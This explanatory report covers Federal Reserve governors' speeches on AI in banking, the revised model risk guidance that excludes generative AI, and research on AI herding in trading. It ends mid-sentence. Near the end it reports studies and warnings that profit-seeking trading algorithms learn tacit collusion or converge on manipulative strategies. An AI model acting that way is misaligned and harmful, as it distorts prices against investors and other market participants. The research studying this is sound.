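# Federal Reserve governors' speeches on AI, financial stability and regulation, 2023–2025

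## The speakers, the speeches and the bank rules they refer to

The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States. Its Board of Governors in Washington has up to seven members, who run the system and regulate many of the country's banks. They also vote on interest rates alongside some of the regional Reserve Bank presidents. Between 2023 and 2025, governors Michelle Bowman, Michael Barr, Lisa Cook, Christopher Waller and Philip Jefferson gave speeches that discussed artificial intelligence. They talked about lending, fraud, trading and jobs, and about how supervisors should treat banks that use the technology.

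Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, recalled that in 1997 Governor Susan Phillips had mentioned the use of AI in consumer loan underwriting. The 2023–2025 speeches followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code) to the general public. By 2025 the governors were also discussing agentic AI, which pursues a goal by taking actions on its own.

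### Who spoke, and with what authority

A governor's speech is not binding. Barr, Bowman and Cook each attached a footnote to their AI speeches stating that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their colleagues. To impose a duty on banks, the Board has to adopt a regulation, which requires a vote and normally a public comment period. The Federal Reserve also issues supervisory letters, known as SR letters, to guide examiners and banks. These are not binding either, but they give banks a clearer idea than a speech does of what examiners are likely to look for.

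The Vice Chair for Supervision leads the Board's work on bank supervision and regulation, so a remark from that governor about outdated guidance is a stronger hint than one from another speaker and may well come before a change in the guidance. Barr took the post in July 2022, left it on February 28, 2025, and stayed on the Board as a governor. The post was then vacant until June 9, 2025, when Bowman, a governor since 2018, took it up. Barr gave most of the 2025 speeches after leaving the post. Bowman's main speech of the period, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2024), predates her appointment to it.

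Cook and Waller, both economists, spoke as governors throughout. Cook had spent much of her earlier career studying innovation, and *AI* (Cook, 2025) reflects that background, as it is mostly about productivity and research. Jefferson had been Vice Chair of the Board since September 2023. That is the Board's second-ranking post and is separate from Vice Chair for Supervision.

| Date | Speaker | Venue | Main claim |
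|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Barr | National Fair Housing Alliance, Washington | AI in lending can widen access to credit or repeat old discrimination |
| September 2023 | Cook | National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, Toronto | Generative AI may prove as far-reaching as electric power |
| October 2024 | Cook | Conference of three Reserve Banks, Atlanta | AI may raise productivity, with people still in charge of it |
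| November 2024 | Bowman | Symposium on the financial system, Washington | Regulators need not rush, and should judge AI use by use |
| February 2025 | Barr | Council on Foreign Relations, New York | AI may change the economy by small steps or by a revolution |
| April 2025 | Barr | San Francisco Fed | Young firms built around AI can supply it to established banks |
| April 2025 | Barr | New York Fed | Deepfakes, AI imitations of real people, are a growing threat to banks |
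| May 2025 | Barr | Reykjavík Economic Conference | Large AI-driven changes in work would affect monetary policy |
| July 2025 | Cook | NBER Summer Institute, Cambridge, Massachusetts | AI will affect both employment and prices |
| October 2025 | Waller | DC Fintech Week, Washington | AI's gains come with disruption to jobs |
| November 2025 | Barr | Singapore Fintech Festival | Central banks must adopt AI faster themselves |
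| November 2025 | Cook | Georgetown University, Washington | AI-driven trading could add to risks in markets |
| November 2025 | Jefferson | Cleveland Fed | The AI boom in share prices differs from the dot-com boom |

In Singapore, Barr counted "no fewer than seven" speeches by governors in the previous year with "AI" in the title. The table also has seven from November 2024 to October 2025, if titles that spell out "Artificial Intelligence" are included. Four of those seven are Barr's own, so the count partly reflects one governor's interest. Counting by title also misses speeches such as Barr's July 2023 talk on fair housing, in which AI was one topic.

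### The rules the speeches took for granted

Bowman argued in 2024 that existing frameworks already covered many of AI's risks well. That claim depends on a few documents, most written before ChatGPT was released.

The oldest of the supervisory letters, SR 11-7, covers model risk management, which is how a bank tests, documents and monitors the quantitative models it relies on. The Federal Reserve issued it on April 4, 2011, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the same text in 2017. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the letter to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had trusted complex models that understated how much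 losses would move together under stress, and too few people inside the banks were independent enough to object.

SR 11-7 was meant to ensure that someone raised that objection. Under it, each model had a named owner and an independent validator, and the bank set performance thresholds and monitored the results. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective experts who understand the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. In 2021, another letter, SR 21-8, explained how these principles applied to banks' anti-money-laundering systems.

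Many banks buy their AI from other companies, which makes SR 23-4, the June 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, relevant. Bowman observed that AI often depends on cloud computing companies, licensed generative models and the "core" providers that run a bank's basic account systems. The guidance covers planning, choosing a supplier, the contract, monitoring and ending the relationship. Under it, banks should take more care when more is at stake, and they remain legally responsible when they use a supplier.

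The agencies also plan to replace this guidance. On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a new version, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies called the 2023 text "overly detailed" and said they wanted to encourage responsible innovation. They have since extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and they plan to rescind the 2023 text only once they finish the new one.

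Fair lending law has a firmer legal basis, because Congress wrote it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and requires them to give rejected applicants the reasons. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing, including mortgages. Neither statute exempts decisions made by an algorithm. The duty to give reasons is especially difficult for lenders that use AI, because they will struggle to explain a rejection if they cannot work out why the system made it. Bowman listed fair lending first among the laws that AI use must respect, ahead of cybersecurity, data privacy, third-party risk and copyright.

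The last document, a March 2021 request for information on how financial institutions use AI, set no standard. It was issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the National Credit Union Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists risk management and the barriers to adoption among the request's topics. Bowman pointed out that the agencies had not given a single definition of AI. They had instead listed features and uses, such as voice recognition, the search for patterns in training data, and "dynamic updating", where an algorithm changes without human intervention.

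Bowman had some sympathy with that choice. A narrow definition goes out of date quickly, while a broad one can lead regulators to treat very different tools alike. She judged a definition by its purpose, which in bank regulation is to determine which activities a rule covers. Five years after the request, the agencies had to decide for themselves what to cover.

### SR 26-2 and the exclusion of generative AI

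On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 and SR 21-8 with a single document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if its business extends beyond traditional community banking.

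The agencies kept much of their earlier approach, including effective challenge, validation (generally before first use) and the comparison of a model's outputs with what later happened. They put more weight than before on materiality. A bank decides how much effort to spend on a model based on how much business depends on its output and what the output is for. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than identify it and monitor whether its use is growing.

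The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. The 2011 definition covered quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2026 version requires the method to be "complex", drops the word "mathematical", and explicitly excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

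A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI is still covered, so the guidance applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not to a language model that summarizes the same applicants' documents for a loan officer. The agencies expect a bank to determine the controls for excluded tools through its general risk management and governance practices.

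This exclusion had a limited effect, because SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. Whether or not a tool falls within it, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices, meaning conduct that endangers a bank's solvency or its depositors. For its generative tools, a bank loses an agreed description of good practice that it could follow and then show an examiner.

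Bowman, by then Vice Chair for Supervision, commented on the exclusion ten days later in a speech with the same title as her 2024 one, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies "may require a different approach". The footnote gave a different reason, novelty, which might justify only a temporary exclusion, while overreach is a reason to keep such tools out of model guidance permanently. The speech is also slightly at odds with her 2024 argument, which used model risk as an example of a danger that existing frameworks already addressed.

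### The objection, and what has followed

American Banker's opinion piece accepts that SR 11-7 suited conventional statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it, leaving bankers to work out the controls alone. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative tools and who challenges the results. The piece also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act despite its label. Banks therefore have some reason to doubt that unwritten expectations will be less strict than written ones.

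The argument is strongest on agents. SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with people responsible for it. When several agents share a business process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and an early error can spread through the whole chain before anybody notices. The piece cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. Galileo sells tools for monitoring AI, and its figure does not estimate what would happen in a bank. Even without that figure, responsibility is hard to assign. If a loan goes wrong after passing through five agents, a rule that every model must have an owner would produce five owners, but perhaps none of them would be responsible for the loan.

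The agencies had already given their reason in the footnote when they announced the exclusion, which was that the technology is changing too fast. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes this to mean that definitive guidance is impractical at this pace, but insists that banks must face the risks anyway. Examiners seem to agree. By June 2026 they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. This bears out the prediction that examiners would ask about AI with or without a framework. The agencies also face opposition from the states. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that a group of attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies on agentic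 AI.

In the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Nearly three months later, on July 9, the consulting firm CRA still described the request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

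On November 4, 2026, the OCC, one of the three agencies, acted without the other two and gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of "super intelligence", a term it took from a recent executive order and applies to what had been called AI. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of failure and to how much authority a system has than to how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

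This weakens the argument from speed. The OCC faced the same fast-moving technology, and it responded by calling its framework a "living document" and promising regular updates. But the framework does not fully answer the bankers' complaint. It sets no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do. It is also addressed to OCC examiners, and Federal Reserve examiners do not have to use it.

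## The governors' arguments and scenarios about regulating AI in banks

In November 2024, before she took charge of supervision, Bowman argued for much the same emphasis on consequences that the OCC adopted two years later. Her speech contains little data and is mostly an argument about how regulators should approach a new technology. She concludes that they "need not rush to regulate".

### Bowman's case for waiting

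Bowman objected to a broad definition of AI because it invites an equally broad policy response, which would treat very different uses of AI alike. For example, one bank might have a language model summarize a report for an employee. The summary has no effect by itself, and the employee can catch its mistakes, so this use might save time without adding much risk. Another bank might use AI to judge whether someone with no credit history could repay a loan. That use directly affects a customer and raises harder questions of legal compliance.

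She therefore wanted regulators to adopt what she called "technology agnosticism". They would assess the risk of each use of AI, which depends on its scope and consequences, the data behind it and the firm's ability to manage it. Low-risk uses would get light supervision and high-risk uses closer attention, as in other areas of bank oversight.

Some risks appear only when many people do the same thing. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes Barr's warning in November 2026 that legitimate AI agents acting for ordinary depositors could move money fast enough to accelerate a bank run. No single agent in that example is especially dangerous, and the agents may not belong to the bank, so an examiner who reviewed the bank's own uses one by one could easily miss the problem. Bowman called for regulators to coordinate on wider threats to financial stability,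 but she did not explain how a use-by-use approach would find them.

Bowman then argued that AI already falls under existing law, including the fair lending statutes and the rules on suppliers, so anyone who wants a new rule has to show what the old ones miss. She set out two principles for regulators. The first is to understand AI, which means hiring and training expert staff, though she admitted that regulators compete with private industry for the same few people. The second is to be open to its adoption. She included a gap analysis under the second principle, in which regulators would check the current framework for blind spots before adding to it.

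Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, took a similar view of examiners' tools. But Bowman's order of steps favors the existing rules. She said that regulators are often playing catch-up with the banks at the forefront of innovation. If they must understand the technology before they act, and it keeps moving ahead of them, they could put off new rules indefinitely. She set no deadline and did not say how much understanding would be enough. She also judged that existing frameworks covered many AI risks, although no one had yet done the gap analysis that would test this.

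Bowman conceded that regulators could be too permissive. Poorly managed or monitored AI can harm customers, and generative models sometimes produce false or nonsensical answers (hallucinations). Firms must spend enough on risk management and compliance, and supervision must be nimble. In her view, banks had generally been careful in adopting AI while "others have not", a contrast that bears on her argument about firms outside banking.

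### The regulatory perimeter

Bowman argued that excessive caution is itself a risk. Customers may miss out on better fraud detection or wider access to credit, and activity may move to firms that bank supervisors do not oversee. The regulatory perimeter separates firms under federal banking regulation, such as banks and their affiliates, from other financial firms, such as state-licensed money transmitters. If strict rules push an activity outside the perimeter, it gets less scrutiny and the risk can still spread back to firms inside, a result Bowman called a "façade of safety".

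Bowman's argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much activity a strict rule would drive away and how much safer it would make the rest. She estimated neither. A rule that drives away a tenth of some activity and makes the rest much safer may still be worth having. She also gave no example of an AI activity that had left the banks because of regulation, and she did not explain how the risk would return.

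Her argument also supports closer supervision of nonbanks, a remedy she did not discuss. The Federal Reserve could not do much of this alone, since many of these firms answer to state regulators, and a governor has good reason to concentrate on rules the Board can change. Still, a shift of activity from banks to nonbanks would not by itself be a reason to prefer loosening the rules for banks over tightening them for nonbanks.

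### Waller's argument from history

In *Innovation at the Speed of AI*, Waller (2025) went further than Bowman. He wanted policymakers to "let the disruption occur" and trust that the long-run benefits would exceed the short-run costs. He expected AI to disrupt work and later raise living standards, as electricity, personal computers, the internet and smartphones had, but faster. Half of American homes had electricity by 1920 and 85 percent by 1945. Personal computers took about 20 years to become widespread and the internet took 12, while smartphones became universal in six.

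On jobs, he observed that the harm from a new technology comes before the benefits and is easier to see. When cars arrived, it was obvious that saddlemakers would lose work, but few could foresee that their skills would be useful for making car seats. The US capital stock is seven times its 1950 size after inflation, yet unemployment was 4.4 percent in September 1950 and 4.3 percent in August 2025. This is good evidence that machines don't have to eliminate employment in the long run, but two unemployment rates 75 years apart don't show how workers like the saddlemakers fared in the meantime.

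Waller argued that thirty years earlier the United States had embraced the World Wide Web while regulations and older industries held Europe back, and that America then grew faster. He offered no evidence that regulation was the cause. The United States also had a larger unified market, more venture capital and many of the companies that built the early internet. Isolating the effect of regulation would require comparing places that were similar in those respects but regulated differently, or following one place before and after its rules changed.

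His examples are also technologies that paid off. Financial innovations, such as the complex models that banks trusted before 2008, are a closer precedent for bank regulation, and their record is worse. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, pointed out that even the successful technologies had difficult early years. Electrification took decades to deliver its full gains, partly because manufacturers had to redesign their factories. Railroad companies in the late nineteenth century built more than demand justified, and financial stress followed. Banks that lend to the companies building a new technology can therefore be hurt even if the technology enriches the country in the long run.

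Waller was talking about the economy as a whole and did not oppose any particular bank rule. He accepted that AI was already bringing fraud, bias and cyber threats, and wanted "reasonable steps" against them. The history he cites justifies a general presumption in favor of new technology, but a supervisor cannot use it to decide which steps are reasonable.

### Barr's two scenarios

In *Artificial Intelligence*, delivered ten days before he stepped down as Vice Chair for Supervision, Barr (2025) described two ways generative AI might develop. It might bring incremental change by helping people do what they already do, or transformative change by giving them new abilities, with rapid breakthroughs in fields such as biotechnology, robotics and energy.

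| | Incremental scenario | Transformative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Work | AI assists people in existing jobs and may help weaker performers catch up; some workers have to retrain or change careers | Some current jobs disappear; people may manage groups of AI agents or do work where AI is costly or inefficient |
| Market structure | Productivity rises widely, but companies that invested heavily may lose value if investors expected more | A few firms that control the breakthroughs may dominate; their lead could shrink if AI becomes cheap and widely available |
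| Finance | Community banks offer tailored advice through chatbots; banks make more use of AI in compliance, fraud detection and risk management | Highly personal financial planning and new ways of matching savers with borrowers; AI agents may need new institutions and markets |
| Financial stability | Existing weaknesses and strengths both grow, with no wholesale change in the balance of risks if supervisors keep up | Barr gave no separate assessment |

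The last row has the least detail where finance would change most. In his closing remarks, Barr warned about herding, concentrated risk and market manipulation if generative AI becomes ubiquitous, but he did not tie the warning to either scenario.

Barr said that "scenarios are not predictions of the future," and he expected elements of both to occur at different speeds in different industries. He called the transformative scenario more speculative but did not give a probability for either. Events can therefore hardly prove him wrong, and a regulator with a limited staff cannot use the scenarios to decide which danger to prepare for first. They are more useful for finding measures that make sense in either case, as most of Barr's own recommendations do. He wanted financial institutions to train their staff, check their data for bias and decide where people should remain involved, and he thought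 that frameworks for model risk might need updating.

In the transformative scenario, AI goes beyond analyzing data and in a sense "becomes the scientist", directing the research. A year later, in February 2026, Barr reported that AI was already yielding discoveries in drug development and materials science, and that models had matched or beaten people on competition-level mathematics and doctoral-level science questions. He thought AI might become an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research itself more efficient, as personal computers did. The scenario also requires such advances to reshape whole industries, which he did not yet see in the productivity figures. US productivity had grown strongly for five years, but he traced the start of this growth to the pandemic, when a tight labor market led firms to invest in labor-saving technology. He said AI might have contributed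 more recently, though generative AI had so far spread only modestly.

Barr applied the same method to jobs in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Barr, 2025) and revised it in February 2026, when he described three scenarios. In the first, adoption is gradual and most workers adjust. The second is a "jobless boom", in which AI replaces people so quickly that many cannot find work. In the third, progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or capital, and the main danger is to the financial system rather than to workers. This time he did give a view on likelihood, though without numbers. He said the research so far best fitted gradual adoption, with small effects on total employment and some harm to young people starting out in exposed occupations. In April, Bowman said that AI tools were evolving rapidly, much earlier than many had expected. That makes a stall in their capabilities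 look less likely, but investors could still become unable or unwilling to fund AI.

### Why banks were slow to adopt generative AI

Bowman's worry about overregulation assumes that rules are an important reason for banks' caution. Barr (2025), in *AI, Fintechs, and Banks*, agreed that regulation was one reason and listed several others. Generative models hallucinate and can answer the same question differently on different days, while banks need decisions that are "well-controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". An AI agent that can see customer data and authorize payments is an attractive target for criminals, and a model may reveal private information in its answers. Many banks also keep their data in separate, aging systems that were not designed to work together.

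If Barr is right, lighter rules would remove only one of these obstacles and would not fix a bank's scattered data or unreliable chatbot. He thought the technical problems would become manageable in time. But in November 2026, Reuters reported, he used almost the same list of requirements to describe what AI developers were still struggling to deliver.

Barr expected financial technology firms, or fintechs, to speed up banks' adoption of AI. Fintechs are usually young, with modern systems and a single product to perfect, and they have to show results before their early funding runs out. Banks have customers, long records of customer behavior and experience in controlling risk. Barr described the relationship as a race between speed and scale, in which a fintech has to grow before banks catch up. A fintech might force banks to adopt the technology by taking their customers. It might also sell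 its product to a bank or accept investment from one.

Either way, AI develops outside the regulatory perimeter and banks then quickly adopt it. Barr said banks are responsible for managing the risk of the tools they use, including those they buy. But a bank has to understand how a product works, and the fintech that made it may want to keep that secret. The two also have to agree on who owns the customers' data and whether the fintech may use it to improve its own model.

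### Where Bowman and Barr disagree

Both governors expected some activity to move to nonbanks, but they explained the movement differently. Bowman blamed rules that make it too difficult for banks to use AI, so she wanted to avoid excessive strictness. Barr thought nonbanks might be "more nimble and risk-forward", in which case business could move to them regardless of the rules, and the competition might push banks to use AI more aggressively. On his account, looser rules could weaken the restraints on banks while competition was encouraging them to take more risks.

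The governors agree that AI is useful but disagree about how to regulate it. At a panel in Singapore in November 2025, Barr called himself "very bullish" on AI's productivity gains, according to Lee (2025), in *US Fed governor cautions on easing safeguards*. But he feared that the United States would let the "pendulum swing too far" and lower its guardrails, according to Bloomberg Law's report on the same event, *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025).

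When the agencies took generative AI out of the model guidance in April 2026, they created a rough test of Bowman's argument that bank rules drive activity to nonbanks. If she is right, the banks that examiners had held most closely to the old guidance should since have adopted generative tools faster than other banks and gained ground on nonbanks that offer the same services. A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because the technology improved over the same months.

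If Barr is right, competition changes how carefully banks work. One could check this by comparing businesses where fintechs compete hard, such as payments, with those where they barely compete. Where competition is stronger, banks would be expected to test their AI less thoroughly or suffer more errors and losses. Both effects may exist, and the choice of policy would then depend on which is larger.

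The governors have not given enough data to resolve this question. Barr cited a Census survey in which 17 percent of US businesses reported using AI in December 2025, as did about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. The share was higher in finance and insurance, but he did not separate banks from their nonbank rivals. In July 2026, in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) reported a noticeable increase in AI use by banks of all sizes, but gave no numbers or cause.

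### Bowman in charge of supervision

By April 2026, Bowman could act on her principles. In a speech that month, published on May 1, she still began with how a bank would use an AI tool. She wanted to know whether the bank would rely on it for material tasks, how many employees could access it, and whether it directly affected customers, as in credit decisions. She also still wanted banks, especially small ones, to have the flexibility to manage AI in their own way.

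But SR 26-2, the model guidance she defended in the same speech, defines its scope by technology. It excludes generative AI whether the tool helps decide on loans or tidies up meeting notes. In 2024 she had told regulators not to fixate on the technology. She could reply that generative AI fitted the guidance badly and that banks must still control it through their other risk management practices. That is a fair defense if those practices treat lending decisions differently from meeting notes.

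The order of events is harder to reconcile with her earlier view that regulators must understand AI before they consider changing their approach. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk management guidance, which was as much a change as adding guidance would have been. Ten days later, in April 2026, she was still asking which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, and the agencies had not yet issued their planned request for information from banks.

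Bowman had also narrowed the aims of supervision in general, so that the Federal Reserve would give priority to material financial risks and the problems that cause banks to fail. An AI system that wrongly turns down loan applicants may do a lot of harm without threatening the bank's survival. Fair lending law still applies to it, and Bowman (2026), in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, repeated in July that credit decisions raise harder compliance problems than other uses. In the same speech, she left each bank to decide when and how to innovate and promised that supervisors would not micromanage that decision.

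Bowman's approach comes closest to being worked out in an international report on sound practices for adopting AI. She started work on the report as chair of a committee of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries. The draft called for a lighter touch on lower-risk uses and for controls in proportion to a firm's size and complexity. Bowman stressed that the practices in the draft were not the only responsible way to use AI. The final version has 12 practices, according to Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

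Bowman's approach has met political resistance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Bowman wanted bank boards to act early against cyber incidents but still insisted on oversight suited to each bank's size and complexity, according to Campbell (2026) in *Bowman*.

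Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors had published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, so many banks may first encounter risk tiers for AI in a state examination.

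## What theory and experiments show about AI in trading

In February 2025, Barr warned about herding, concentrated risk and market manipulation. He was concerned in part that AI agents directed to maximize profit might converge on manipulative strategies and contribute to bubbles and crashes.

Nine months later Cook (2025), who chairs the Board's Committee on Financial Stability, reviewed the research on these dangers in *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, a speech at Georgetown University. She found early evidence that AI could either stabilize or destabilize prices. Trading algorithms are decades old, but most follow rules that people wrote. She was concerned that generative AI can review large amounts of data and then, by itself, deploy a strategy that people may not understand.

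### Herding and correlated trading

Traders can buy or sell together without copying each other. Suppose ten funds use similar software to read an inflation report, and all ten sell bonds within a second. This is correlated trading, because each fund acted on its own reading of the news. In herding, a trader whose own information points to buying sells anyway because everyone else is selling. The two may need different remedies. Hiding other people's trades might stop herding, but it would not stop funds with similar software from selling at the same time.

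Correlated trading can harm markets or help them. Cook cited work by Robert Jarrow and Philip Protter (2012) in which fast algorithms that respond independently to the same signal can make prices more volatile and push them away from an asset's value. She also cited studies of high-frequency traders by Alain Chaboud and colleagues (2014) and Evangelos Benos and colleagues (2017), in which correlated trading helped prices absorb new information without adding volatility. Arbitrage strategies also help when many algorithms use them. If a share costs less on one exchange than on another, algorithms that all buy it on the cheaper exchange and sell it on the other will close the gap.

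Much therefore depends on whether the shared signal is right. These studies are about conventional algorithms, and Cook acknowledged that researchers were only starting to ask whether generative AI makes trading more or less correlated.

### The Federal Reserve's herding experiment

Cook relied on an experiment by two Federal Reserve economists when she discussed herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a laboratory trading game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. They averaged the results from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

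The game has one asset, which starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70 percent of the time. Before seeing the signal, traders state what they would do for each color. A computer then picks one of them to trade, and a market maker adjusts the price. A trader who would buy on either color is ignoring the signal, which counts as herding if most earlier trades were purchases and as contrarian trading if most were sales.

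Hansen and Lee ran two main versions. In one, everybody knows that all the traders have information, so the price fully reflects past trades and copying is never profitable. In the other, the market maker thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that any news exists, so the price responds too slowly to past trades and copying is sometimes profitable.

| Share of decisions | Humans, copying never pays | AI, copying never pays | Humans, copying sometimes pays | AI, copying sometimes pays |
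|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good news and sell on bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herding | about 5% | 0% | about 6% | 0% |
| Contrarian trading | about 9% | 9% | about 2% | 0% |

The models never herded. Hansen and Lee used simulations to estimate the human rates of herding and contrarian trading in a 2026 revision, because the original study had not published them. These estimates suggest that the professionals did not herd much either. More often they declined to trade regardless of the signal, in 12 percent of decisions in one version and 16.5 percent in the other. The experiment therefore supports Cook's statement that AI may be less prone to herding than people are, but the people in it herded too little for AI to improve on them much.

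The models' reasoning is less reassuring than their scores. In one session, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and declined to trade once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy on good news and sell on bad. It avoided herding because it ignored useful evidence in the earlier trades. A trader with a signal knows that the news is real and that the earlier trades almost certainly came from other people with signals. Given those trades, the asset is worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one. Both values are above the price, so the profitable choice was to buy either way.

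Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would be profitable. In the version of the game where it sometimes is, the models now herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A trading firm would want that improvement but would find it hard to get, because it would not know the right answer in advance, as the experimenters did, and so could not put it in the instructions.

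Another variation changed only the colors. The models did as well as before when green marked good news and red marked bad, but when the colors were reversed, they sold on good news and bought on bad in a quarter of decisions. All of these errors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned at length before answering, was hardly affected. Newer models may therefore avoid this particular mistake, but similar errors remain a concern in markets, where a familiar signal can change its meaning in a crisis.

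### What a laboratory task cannot show

The game gives each trader a separate signal, so their mistakes are independent. Real traders who ask the same model to interpret the same news would share its mistakes. The 2026 revision acknowledges that using AI this way could make traders' signals more alike and raise correlation. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* links herding among AI agents to overlap in the information they retrieve. In a theoretical paper, *AI Information Cascades*, people who share an AI signal are more likely to follow the crowd when that signal is less precise than the private information of others.

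In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded in a type of experimental market that usually produces bubbles when people take part. The models kept prices near the asset's underlying value, but their strategies varied less than people's do. This similarity is good for prices as long as the models value the asset correctly, but if they are wrong, fewer traders will be on the other side of their trades.

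These models do not always resist the crowd. Two of the four in the Fed experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, followed the majority in a different test unrelated to trading. Groups of agents can reach a consensus even without information about which option is better, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate in groups of 1,000, the largest tested, while the estimated limit for Llama 3 70B was about 30, as ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reported. In the trading game, the models could base their calculations on a private signal. They might conform more when their own evidence runs out, as it would in a market panic.

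The game has no borrowed money, margin calls or investors demanding their cash back, all of which can force people to sell in a crisis regardless of what they believe. It also has no real stakes for a model. Hansen and Lee set the value of the game's currency at zero and then at a million pounds a unit, and the models' decisions barely changed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* noted in October 2026 that no experiment had yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

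To get closer to a market, Hansen and Lee simulated 100 rounds of trading, with traders who behaved as the people or models in the experiment had. Prices approached the true value quickly when AI agents traded, even if half the traders were human. Prices usually converged faster still when the agents had advice on when to herd, but in a few runs a wrong early signal started a cascade and the price ended almost 100 points from the true value. An average would hide these few terrible outcomes, which a financial stability regulator has to worry about. *Machine Spirits* (2026), another study of language models in asset markets, concluded that it is hard to predict whether such markets will produce a bubble.

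Less herding would not always mean more stability, either. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of the Fed paper, Liu wrote that AI could increase or reduce herding, and that herding could increase or reduce instability. For example, depositors who follow others out of an insolvent bank are herding, but they may be right to leave.

### How trading algorithms can learn to collude

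Collusion differs from herding in that it requires traders to coordinate rather than just imitate each other. In tacit collusion, competitors reach a jointly profitable outcome without agreement or communication. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) showed that simple learning algorithms can do this in a simulated market.

A few speculators in this market know what the asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell at random (noise traders), and a third group responds to the price without using information about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price, trying to limit both pricing errors and the cost of holding inventory. A speculator who knows that the asset is underpriced wants to buy it without revealing this, because a large order pushes up the price. If the speculators compete, each buys a little more before the others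 do, and the price moves toward the true value. If they all limit their orders, the price stays wrong for longer and they all earn more.

Dou and colleagues gave the speculators' decisions to Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate of how good each possible order is in each situation, and after a trade it revises the estimate for the order it has just used. It mostly chooses the order with the best estimate and sometimes tries another. Dou and colleagues write the problem as

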